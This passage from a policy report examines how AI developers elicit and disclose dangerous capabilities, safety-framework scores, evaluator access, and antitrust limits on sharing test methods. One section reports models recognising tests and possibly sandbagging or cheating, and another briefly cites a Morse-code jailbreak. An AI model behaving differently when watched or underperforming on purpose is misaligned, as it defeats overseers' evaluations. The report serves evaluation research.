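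One criterion covers elicitation. For full marks, a framework has to justify the claim that the company's methods would bring out at least as much ability as a realistic attacker could, and give details such as the amount of computation used for fine-tuning.

| Score on elicitation | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90% | OpenAI |
| 75% | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| 25% | Amazon |
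| 0% | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The median here is 37.5%, about twice the overall median, but it hides a split between companies that have plainly thought about the problem and five whose frameworks do not address it at all. (SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write G42's framework, as it discloses.)

Anthropic's entry shows how the scoring works. The elicitation criterion belongs to a group of five on how a company tests for dangerous abilities:

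| Criterion | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation matches what attackers could do | 30% | 75% | 22.5 |
| Evaluations recur at a set frequency | 25% | 100% | 25.0 |
| Results allow for later gains from tools or fine-tuning | 15% | 50% | 7.5 |
| Third parties vet the protocols | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Third parties replicate the evaluations | 15% | 50% | 7.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 64.0 |

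Anthropic scored 75% on elicitation because its framework acknowledges the need to match realistic attackers and lists some methods, but gives no quantities. It got full marks on frequency as the only company to tie new evaluations to both fixed intervals and growth in training computation. Its total of 64% is the highest of the twelve. OpenAI's total is 36%, despite its higher elicitation score, mostly because it scored zero on frequency.

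Elicitation has little influence on the overall ranking. The elicitation criterion makes up 30% of the score for its group of five, and that group makes up 40% of the monitoring score. Monitoring is half of the risk treatment score, which is a quarter of the total. The elicitation criterion therefore carries 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 1.5% of the total, so a company that went from publishing nothing about its elicitation to publishing an exemplary account would gain 1.5 points overall.

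Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments rather than practice, so a company with good practice but sparse documents scores too low, and one that promises much but does little scores too high. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework had committed it to share evaluation results. Their scores also fit poorly with the examples from AI Lab Watch. OpenAI has the best elicitation score, yet AI Lab Watch faulted it for allowing its models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic scored 75%, but METR got more than twice Anthropic's own result from the same model. The scores are also becoming outdated, as the study used Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

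On one criterion all twelve companies scored zero. None had committed itself to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

### What developers tell outside evaluators

A developer may tell an evaluator in confidence what it leaves out of its public documents. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts such arrangements into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

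| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can do with the model | Query it, read its reasoning, switch off safety filters, use versions without safety training | Fine-tune it on any data, see the probability of each token it produces | Inspect and change its internal states |
| What the evaluator learns about the developer's methods | The system prompt (standing instructions), the available tools, general assertions about internal tests and elicitation | A detailed description of the internal evaluation methods, plus the settings used to run the model | The design of the scaffold, full internal reports and transcripts |
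| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or for cases where the release decision depends on the result. They believe the levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

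Evaluators get most of the know-how only at the higher levels of this scale. An AL1 evaluator may get only a yes or a no, as when OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an answer can warn an evaluator of a gap between the two sets of results but doesn't help close it. To reproduce the internal result, an evaluator would need the developer's scaffold, which comes only with AL3. In practice, access doesn't always follow these levels. OpenAI also gave METR a setup guide to its Codex harness in 2026.

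Outside evaluators have had less time than even AL1 calls for. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some developers have gone beyond AL1 on model access by letting outsiders fine-tune a model or see token probabilities. But according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tried the deepest form of access on a closed model. They worked from public information, so the actual arrangements may be better or worse than their levels suggest.

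Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access worked under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. System cards often omitted the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names, which makes it hard for another company to find and work with them.

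Brundage and colleagues don't think fuller publication would solve this, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose independent auditors who would see the confidential material and publish only their conclusions. Such an auditor could confirm that a developer's elicitation was good without revealing how it worked. The public would then know whether to trust the score, but other developers would learn only whatever general lessons about the method the auditor could pass on. The proposal also grades how much confidence an audit deserves on four "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4, which are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3.

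### Two readings of silence

A developer that says little about its elicitation may be protecting a valuable method or hiding a weak one. Other teams lose out when a valuable method is kept private, but hiding a weak one probably hurts the developer itself most, because nobody can point out what it is doing wrong.

Most of the visible evidence suggests that developers' methods are weak. Anthropic disclosed that its tests lacked some techniques, and others got higher scores on RE-Bench and on Meta's hacking tests. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, similarly argues that alignment assessments, which test whether a model has harmful tendencies, are less reliable than developers' reports suggest, partly because the tests of a model's ability to act covertly are "plausibly underelicited". But the cases from AI Lab Watch are hand-picked and more than a year old. They also come from tests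 that outsiders could repeat or that the company had scored twice, so they would not reveal a method that a developer kept entirely to itself.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that most developers' reported scores agreed closely with its own. Systematic exaggeration seems to be rare. However, developers want to do well on GPQA, and a scaffold can do little to improve answers to multiple-choice questions, so we can't infer from this result how hard the same companies try on tests of weapons-related capabilities.

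Silence itself might seem to be evidence, but it counts only if strong and weak developers differ in how often they stay silent. Let p be the probability, before looking at the report, that the developer's method is strong. Let s be the chance that a developer with a strong method says nothing about it, and w the same chance for a weak one. Then

P(strong | silent) = s·p / (s·p + w·(1 − p)).

With p = 0.5 and both chances at 0.9, the answer is still 0.5, so the reader has learned nothing. If some strong developers would rather take credit for their work, so that s falls to 0.6, the answer drops to 0.4. If the weak developers talk more instead, perhaps because they have nothing to lose, the answer rises to 0.6. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Measuring them would require a group of developers whose methods were already known to be good or bad, and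 the published documents don't identify one.

Fuller reports would help, but only partly, because a report that mentions fine-tuning could describe a thorough job or a poor one. The password experiments showed that much depends on the quality of the worked answers, which the word "fine-tuning" doesn't reveal. Both readings could also be true of the same company, which might have superb methods for the coding agents it sells and mediocre ones for its biology tests, especially if different teams are responsible.

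A second score on the same tasks is much better evidence, as the RE-Bench and Meta cases show. Outsiders could produce one in those cases because they had both the tasks and the model. When the questions in a weapons test are secret, only the developer's staff and people the developer lets in can produce a second score.

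## Arguments for keeping evaluation methods private

A developer can give at least five reasons for saying little about its tests: commercial value, contamination, evaluation awareness, hazard, and the effort and risk of documenting methods. Some of these are good reasons not to publish the methods but poor reasons not to share them with another developer in confidence.

### Tests as training material

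A method that improves a model's performance in a test usually improves its performance for customers too. For example, the memory settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 were features of a service that OpenAI sells.

Test tasks can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes the successful strategies more likely. This requires tasks, a grader and an environment, meaning the files, programs and tools that the model can act on. The tester with 100 faulty programs already has all three, and her grader could supply the training signal without any changes.

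Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment vendors for an Epoch AI newsletter. They found that buyers use the same environments for training and for benchmarks, although one vendor's employee estimated that demand for training was 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. Buyers also save the transcripts of successful attempts and train models on them directly. Most interviewees who gave a price said $200 to $2,000 per task, so the tester's 100 programs might cost $20,000 to $200,000. Exclusive access costs four or five times as much.

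Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies that sell RL environments, most of them under exclusive contracts. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, reports that one vendor, Ooak, claims annualized revenue above $100 million from simulated office work and licensed company data. Barber and Denain also cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Much of this information comes from vendors and unnamed insiders, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the market is clearly large.

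A drawback of exchanging item-level results is that a list of the tasks a model fails is worth money. Halluminate tests models on financial work and builds training environments for the tasks they fail. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a benchmark of 88 tasks based on company acquisitions, on which the best of seven models averaged 51%. Halluminate's chief executive told Fortune that four of the top five American labs with closed models are paying customers. Labs also try to keep their data needs private. Kourabi and Patel recount that after Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, a large data contractor, several other labs mostly stopped using it so that Meta couldn't see which data they wanted most.

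Exclusive contracts for RL environments seem to protect less than their price suggests, because they keep the tasks private but not all of the know-how. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that a vendor that can't resell an environment still remembers the mistakes it made while building it, and avoids them when it builds a similar one for one of the buyer's competitors. Surge AI, one of the larger vendors, advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work."

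Tasks also lose value as models improve. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for training. A developer that waited a year to release its tasks would probably give up little, but by then the tasks might be too easy to serve as a test.

Some developers have a commercial reason to share know-how. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic gives some new vendors tips on building environments, probably because it wants many competing suppliers and lower prices.

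The commercial argument is weakest for tests of abilities that no developer wants to sell. Nobody offers customers a model that is better at making weapons, so a good method for measuring that ability earns little directly. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, lists risk evaluations among the areas where rivals could gain by cooperating. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information. The comparison works less well for hacking tests, because the ability to find faults in software is commercially valuable as well as dangerous.

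### Contamination

The risk of contamination is a strong argument for hiding test questions, but it justifies less secrecy than it first appears to.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types by the remedy that each one defeats. Applied to the test of finding software faults, they look like this:

| Type | How it could happen | Does hiding the questions prevent it? |
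|---|---|---|
| Direct | The programs and their known faults are in the training data | Yes |
| Derivative | The public fault reports behind the questions are in the training data | No |
| Temporal | The test asks the model to predict which program will prove faulty, but the answer came out before training ended | No |
| Distributional | The programs are new but follow a pattern that is very common in the training data | No |
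| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Partly |

Angulo and colleagues claim that a private test set prevents only the first type. This seems slightly too strong, because a private test set also prevents a model from looking up the questions online during a test. But the model may still find answers on the test machine, as Opus 4.8 Max did when it looked up software fixes in the version history.

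Readers can judge the risk of acquired contamination only if they know how the test was run, including whether the model had internet access and whether anyone read the transcripts. Benchmark developers can't assess this risk in advance because it depends on the run. Contamination is therefore a reason to keep the questions private and to publish more about the method.

Current reports fall well short of this. Angulo and colleagues had two coders review 41 documents, and found that 13% stated how much elicitation effort went into the score and none addressed all five types. The 13% is a rough figure because the coders often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

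A developer can also publish some of the questions and hold back the rest. If a model scores 80% on the public part and 60% on an equally difficult hidden part, contamination is a likely explanation. ISED recommends this check but warns that the hidden part has to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that exposure makes a question less useful for distinguishing strong models from weak ones, and that much of a contaminated benchmark's remaining value lies in its hard, unexposed questions. If so, the hidden part should also include many hard questions.

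Sharing questions privately with a rival reduces the risk of general contamination, but the rival could train on them. An impartial third party could instead keep the questions and run them on both companies' models. ISED considers bodies like the state institutes suitable for this role.

### Evaluation awareness

Later models could learn what tests look like from published papers, prompts and transcripts. Models that recognise a test may behave better than usual, underperform on purpose, or look for ways to cheat. Models can already recognise many tests, but it is unclear how much published material contributes to this.

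Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They report AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest:

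| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Anthropic's oldest model here was also its smallest, so size may explain part of that difference. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not check.

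Models also sometimes remark on a test without being asked. In 2025 Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of runs in scheming tests, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports a rate of about 9% for Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend.

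None of these measurements isolates the effect of publication. *The Evaluation Differential* describes the most suggestive case, in which a model guessed mid-test that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a public benchmark of web research. To name the benchmark, the model must have seen the name in its training data or online during the run.

There is also evidence that evaluation awareness has other causes. Li and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's o3 in which reasoning about the test emerged purely from reinforcement learning on ordinary abilities. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a model to tell people what they want to hear also increased its evaluation awareness. The same paper used invented documents claiming that models write a certain kind of Python annotation only when researchers are testing them. This resembles the feared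 mechanism, but documents invented to convey one clear message may teach a model far more than ordinary papers scattered through a huge body of text.

A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same text, but with all published evaluation papers and transcripts removed for one copy, and then compare their AUROC. This might be affordable with a small model. Until someone runs it, the case for withholding ordinary methods on this ground looks weak to moderate. The case for withholding full transcripts is stronger because they show exactly what a model is given during a test.

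Secrecy would also make evaluation awareness harder to measure. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions chosen to work well on one model could understate another model's awareness by up to 0.08 AUROC. Evaluators can correct this elicitation gap only if they know how others chose their questions. Li and colleagues, who include two UK AISI researchers, published their software and data, so they presumably thought the benefit outweighed the risk. Developers could also exchange transcripts privately and keep them out of training data, which would help them remove the clues that let models recognize a test.

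### Hazard

Some elicitation methods would be useful to criminals. Song and colleagues mention a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the model's release. Anyone who read about that method could use it, without computing power or special access.

According to their statement, a developer or country that finds a new system could help criminals worldwide may want to warn others, even competitors. But methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities, as opposed to testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". In practice this distinction is blurry, because an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to try hard to draw it out.

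For each of its three exceptions to openness, ISED suggests what evaluators can still disclose:

| Withhold from the public | What evaluators can still publish | Who might see more |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets with dangerous content | How they made and checked the dataset, and perhaps some harmless invented examples | Vetted recipients with a legitimate need |
| Lessons from attacks on a model's safeguards | A general description that doesn't reveal the attack | The model's developer and state institutes |
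| Test questions at risk of contamination | Some of the questions, with scores for the published and hidden parts | Impartial bodies that hold the rest |

For the second row, ISED mentions the developer of the tested model as a possible recipient, but not that developer's rivals, even though the same attack may work on their models. Its examples don't rule rivals out, however, and a rival with a serious safety team could reasonably count as a trusted party.

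Much elicitation know-how is not hazardous in this sense. Advice to preserve a model's memory, repair a broken grader or allow more tokens is already public and applies equally to harmless tasks. The hazard is greatest when a method is specific to weapons or hacking and the reader can obtain a suitable model, especially one with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Worked answers for fine-tuning are probably the clearest case, because the password experiments needed so few of them.

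The market for training environments also makes evaluators' secrecy less effective. ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors that sell data to Chinese labs, and warns that coding environments can improve a model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Withholding evaluation tasks does little to stop a lab that can buy similar ones, though it still matters for people who can't afford them.

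Sharing a method with a few trusted teams is much safer than publishing it, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of teams. If each team independently has a 2% chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak rises from 2% with one team to about 18% (1 − 0.98^10) with ten. If a method is very dangerous, it may be best to share it with very few teams.

### Paperwork and embarrassment

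Writing up a method takes time from people who may have only days to test the next model. How much time depends heavily on what they write. A guide that lets a stranger rebuild a scaffold could take weeks, whereas a list of settings takes minutes if the harness already records them. Angulo and colleagues offer a form with four fields: which parts of the test the score covers, how much elicitation went into it, what the tester did about contamination, and whether the tester regenerated the questions. "Unknown" is a valid answer to each. Such a form would show two teams where their methods differ so they could discuss it, though it would not teach another team how to evaluate a model.

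Developers may also fear that sharing their methods would reveal weaknesses in them. Anthropic's admission about its missing techniques exposed it to criticism, and Meta looked careless when other researchers got a far higher score on its hacking tests. Lawyers also worry that internal documents could count against a developer after an accident if they show that it knew of a stronger test but relied on a weaker one. There is little direct evidence of how much these fears affect decisions, since a company that withholds a report to avoid embarrassment is unlikely to say so. The companies have not promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings freely, which is consistent with these fears but does not prove that they are the reason.

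For the public, avoiding embarrassment is the worst of the five reasons, because the reports that would most embarrass a developer are those that reveal poor testing, which outsiders most need to see. Other developers can mostly learn from these reports without knowing which company they came from. An intermediary could collect accounts of failed tests and share them anonymously, although with so few developers, the others might guess the source.

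### Two developers and a choice

Suppose developers A and B each have a useful method that the other lacks. A developer that shares its method loses 2 units of value, in advantage and staff time, and the recipient gains 3. If both share, each has a net gain of 1.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A +1, B +1 | A −2, B +3 |
| **A withholds** | A +3, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by withholding and 1 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −2 by sharing. Withholding is better by 2 in both cases, and the same goes for B. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although both would prefer the outcome in which they share. Neither has to be hostile or foolish for this to happen. (Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.)

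Now suppose they join a group that gives its methods only to members who contribute one. B can no longer withhold and collect 3:

| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | A +1, B +1 | A −2, B 0 |
| **A withholds** | A 0, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

If A expects B to contribute, A does better by contributing, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If A expects B to withhold, A should withhold too, because contributing alone has a payoff of −2. The group has made cooperation stable but hasn't guaranteed it, because each developer still has to trust the other to take part. If A thinks B will contribute with probability p, A does better by contributing when p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or when p is above two thirds.

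The −2 assumes that A loses the full 2 even if nobody receives its method. A spends time on documentation either way, but it loses its advantage only if B gets the method. If documentation accounts for 0.5 of the 2 and the group releases nothing until both have contributed, A risks only 0.5 and is better off contributing once p is above one third. Cooperation is therefore much easier to start when documentation takes little work and the developers exchange methods simultaneously. Engineers at rival steel companies have traded know-how on a similar understanding that favours would be returned.

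The result depends on several other assumptions, some of which seem doubtful for AI developers. One is that the group can recognise a worthless contribution. If B can submit a trivial method without effort and still receive 3, the original problem returns. The group could test each method on held-back tasks before accepting it, though this works better for a scaffold than for advice.

A sharing arrangement also has to keep its methods from developers that contribute nothing. If a fraction f of each method's value leaks to such a developer, it gains 3f by staying out and 1 by joining, so it will stay out if f is above one third. For some kinds of know-how, f could easily be that high, because staff change jobs and vendors carry lessons from one customer to another.

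The example also assumes the developers are equally advanced. If A is far ahead, it may gain only 1 from B's methods and lose 2 by sharing its own, so it should refuse to share regardless of what B does. Companies with the most to teach would then have little reason to join. A larger group may solve this because A would learn from each member, but only if A's losses from sharing don't grow as fast as its gains.

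Finally, sharing is worthwhile overall only if the recipient gains more than the sharer loses. The prices of training environments give a hint about how the two compare. If an environment ordinarily costs P, a buyer that pays 4.5P for exclusivity spends an extra 3.5P to keep it from others. With four serious rivals, that is about 0.9P per rival, slightly less than the P each rival might pay to have it. But both figures are minimums, since the companies might have been willing to pay more, so the comparison is too close to show which is larger. Sharing training tasks may hurt the sharer about as much as it helps the recipient. The sharer should lose much less by sharing know-how that has little effect on products, such as how to detect a broken safety test.

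The payoffs also cover only A and B. If a better test stops a dangerous release, most of the benefit goes to people outside both companies, so sharing can be worthwhile for society even when the developers would lose by it. In that case a voluntary group won't be enough, and someone else would have to pay for the sharing or require it.

### What could go out cheaply

The reasons for secrecy apply much more to some kinds of know-how than to others. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence for each reason, not measurements. They don't account for trade-secret and competition law, which could add further drawbacks to sharing.

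| Know-how | Commercial value | Contamination | Evaluation awareness | Hazard | Paperwork and embarrassment | Cheapest way to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, attempts and token limits | Low | None | Low | Low | Low | Publish |
| Faults found in public harnesses | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Publish |
| Ways to check a grader | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Publish the general method |
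| Failed methods and common kinds of failure | Medium | Low | Low | Low, except for weapons and hacking | Medium | Pass on without company names |
| Item-level results without the questions | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Exchange between developers |
| Advanced scaffolds | High | Low | Low | Medium | High | Publish a basic version |
| Full transcripts | High | High | High | Depends on the subject | High | Publish summaries, exchange samples privately |
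| Test questions and answers | High | High | Medium | Depends on the subject | Low | Publish a sample, leave the rest with a third party |
| Prompts and training examples for dangerous abilities | Low for weapons, high for hacking | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Tell a few vetted recipients |

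## Legal analysis of rivals sharing safety methods

Developers that want to exchange test methods may hesitate because they are competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only to agreements, so a developer that independently decides to publish a method or delay a model does not violate it.

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains. Some, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, are illegal "per se", so good motives are no defence once a plaintiff proves the agreement existed. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute flagrant violations as crimes.

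Courts normally assess exchanges of information under the rule of reason. They look at how many competitors there are, how recent and specific the information is, and whether it helps the companies predict each other's prices or output. The small number of frontier developers counts against them, but a method for testing a model reveals nothing about the model's future price.

### Sharing a method, agreeing on a test, agreeing to slow down

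Developers could cooperate on the invented test of finding software faults in at least three ways, with very different legal risks:

| Act | Example | Usual treatment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a test method | A sends B its scaffold and a list of prompts that failed | Rule of reason, low risk | The exchange also reveals product plans |
| Agreeing on a common test | A and B both adopt the same 100 programs and the same scoring | Rule of reason, low to medium risk | The test shuts out a competitor |
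| Agreeing to slow development | A and B promise not to release any model that solves more than half the programs before spring | Possibly illegal per se | The agreement itself restricts output |

The risk in the first row depends on what else developers share with the method. A rival learns little from item-level results on a released model that it couldn't learn by testing the model itself. But the same results on an unreleased model show how good the next product will be, and a rival could adjust its own release to match. Developers could reduce this risk by comparing methods on older models, or by giving the results to an intermediary that reports only where the methods differ.

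Joint standards are common in American industry and mostly lawful, but companies have used them against competitors. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas burner maker claimed that an industry association had refused it a seal of approval based on tests its competitors influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. A common AI test could do similar harm if large developers designed it around their own scaffolds and customers then refused to buy any model that had not passed.

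The third act is the riskiest because customers directly lose out by getting a product later or getting a weaker one. A safety motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the association could not argue that competition itself was harmful. Holland & Knight advise that a court would see an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from an agreement to slow down together.

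An agreement to share technology can also slow its adoption. In the 1950s American car makers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing on the controls and to delay installing them. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement restricted their exchange of confidential information about the technology. The case gives a developer's lawyer some reason to be nervous about even the first row of the table.

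### Existing routes

Companies that want more certainty already have three routes, none of which Congress or the agencies designed for AI evaluation.

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for federal antitrust enforcement, said in a joint policy statement on cybersecurity that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this covers threat indicators, attack signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. The reasoning should extend easily to a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, because such a prompt is much like a software vulnerability, but it applies less clearly to a scaffold that makes a model better at biology.

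Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review. They describe what they plan to do, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In a 2000 business review, the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information on cyber threats. This route can cover any of the three acts, but only for the plan the companies describe, and the department can change its mind if the facts turn out differently. It also can't prevent lawsuits by states or private parties, although Mondaq notes that courts may find the agencies' guidance persuasive.

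The third route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended. It covers joint research and development, including testing and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of their agreement, anyone who successfully sues over the disclosed project can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. The Act does not protect exchanges of sales or price information that the project doesn't need. A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to standards bodies, which could help a future standards body for AI testing, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

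The reduction in damages can decide whether sharing is worthwhile. In the earlier example of two developers, each gained 1 unit when both shared. Suppose each now sees a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit over damage worth 20 units. With triple damages the expected cost is 3 × 0.02 × 20 = 1.2, which is more than the gain. With single damages it is 0.4, so sharing still pays. (The figures are invented, and they leave out legal fees.)

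In 2023 the agencies withdrew health care policy statements that had included a safe harbour for certain information exchanges, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Developers therefore have less official guidance to rely on than companies had a few years ago.

### European guidance

Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, a joint standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A voluntary common test with published rules could meet all four conditions, but a secret test that a few developers require of one another would fail most of them and need a closer assessment.

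In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that some of their technical cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on dosing software. By analogy, AI developers could build an evaluation harness together but could not agree to limit their testing to what the law requires.

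### The waiver debate of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models until safety research catches up. His first step, embedded evaluators, needs no agreement between competitors. His second is coordination between companies in democratic countries, and he wrote that some useful forms of this are "legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote, he mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers.

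According to Holland & Knight's summary, this second step could include checkpoints. If a model showed a certain ability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, its developer would have to meet agreed safety requirements before developing or releasing it further. The proposal therefore involves all three acts, because a checkpoint combines a common test with an agreement to hold back models that fail it, and the companies would probably need to share methods to make the test work.

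Press reports then described the request differently. PYMNTS, in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, described a narrow waiver that would let companies develop safety standards together. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, described a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS readers would have been thinking mostly about the second row of the table, and Koenig's readers about the third. Few people seem to have been asking about the first row alone.

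The officials quoted by Mondaq were mostly sceptical, for different reasons. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep smaller ones out. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Only Kanter's argument directly concerns whether developers may share methods.

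Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, also suggested that existing law leaves enough room for labs to coordinate on safety. He invited the labs to bring him specific concerns and said they "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering updated guidance. Some commentators outside government were harsher. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

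In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about the issue and published their answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful, for instance through business reviews, if the agencies responded promptly. One suggested that a standards body could handle safety concerns under current law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third objected to weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that *Professional Engineers* may rule it out and that the agencies have no expertise in it.

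The Chamber asked only about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the answers are weak evidence about sharing test methods. However, experts who see no need for an exemption in that case, which is the hardest, would presumably see even less need for one in the easiest case, where companies share test methods.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

In July 2026, well before Amodei's essay, senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would create two exemptions from antitrust law.

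The bill's first provision would let companies exchange information, software, data and staff to evaluate, test for or protect against certain risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft by foreign adversaries. The provision would cover most of the know-how discussed so far, including the loan of an experienced tester. The second provision would let companies agree to delay or limit development or release if they first notify the Justice Department in writing. The bill treats sharing and slowing down separately, but a legislator who supports only sharing would still have to accept or amend the second provision.

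The bill does not explicitly mention common tests. The first exemption would probably apply if A and B only exchange a test, but if they agree to hold back models that fail it, they would need the second exemption and would have to give notice. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from Banks's office, quotes a Google executive saying the bill would help companies collaborate on standards and benchmarks. This is plausible but goes further than the bill's text.

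The protection requires a company that receives a method to use it only for safety purposes and to have internal controls against other uses. This is easy for a set of biology questions but much harder for a scaffold with better memory, because engineers who have seen it can hardly forget it when they return to work on products. The exemption is also a defence that a company would have to prove in court after being sued. And the Justice Department could still stop an arrangement by showing that it was likely to increase the risks overall.

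In June, Latta had offered a similar text for the House version of the annual defence bill (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). His version would give companies less certainty, because they would lose the exemption if the Justice Department or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

Adding the exemption to the defence bill was attractive because Congress passes one every year. On 13 July, Schiff and Banks submitted a joint amendment to the Senate version, according to the Congressional Record. It probably contained their exemption. The next day, the Senate failed to open debate on the bill by a vote of 50 to 46 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow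 exemption in the legislation earlier in the year.

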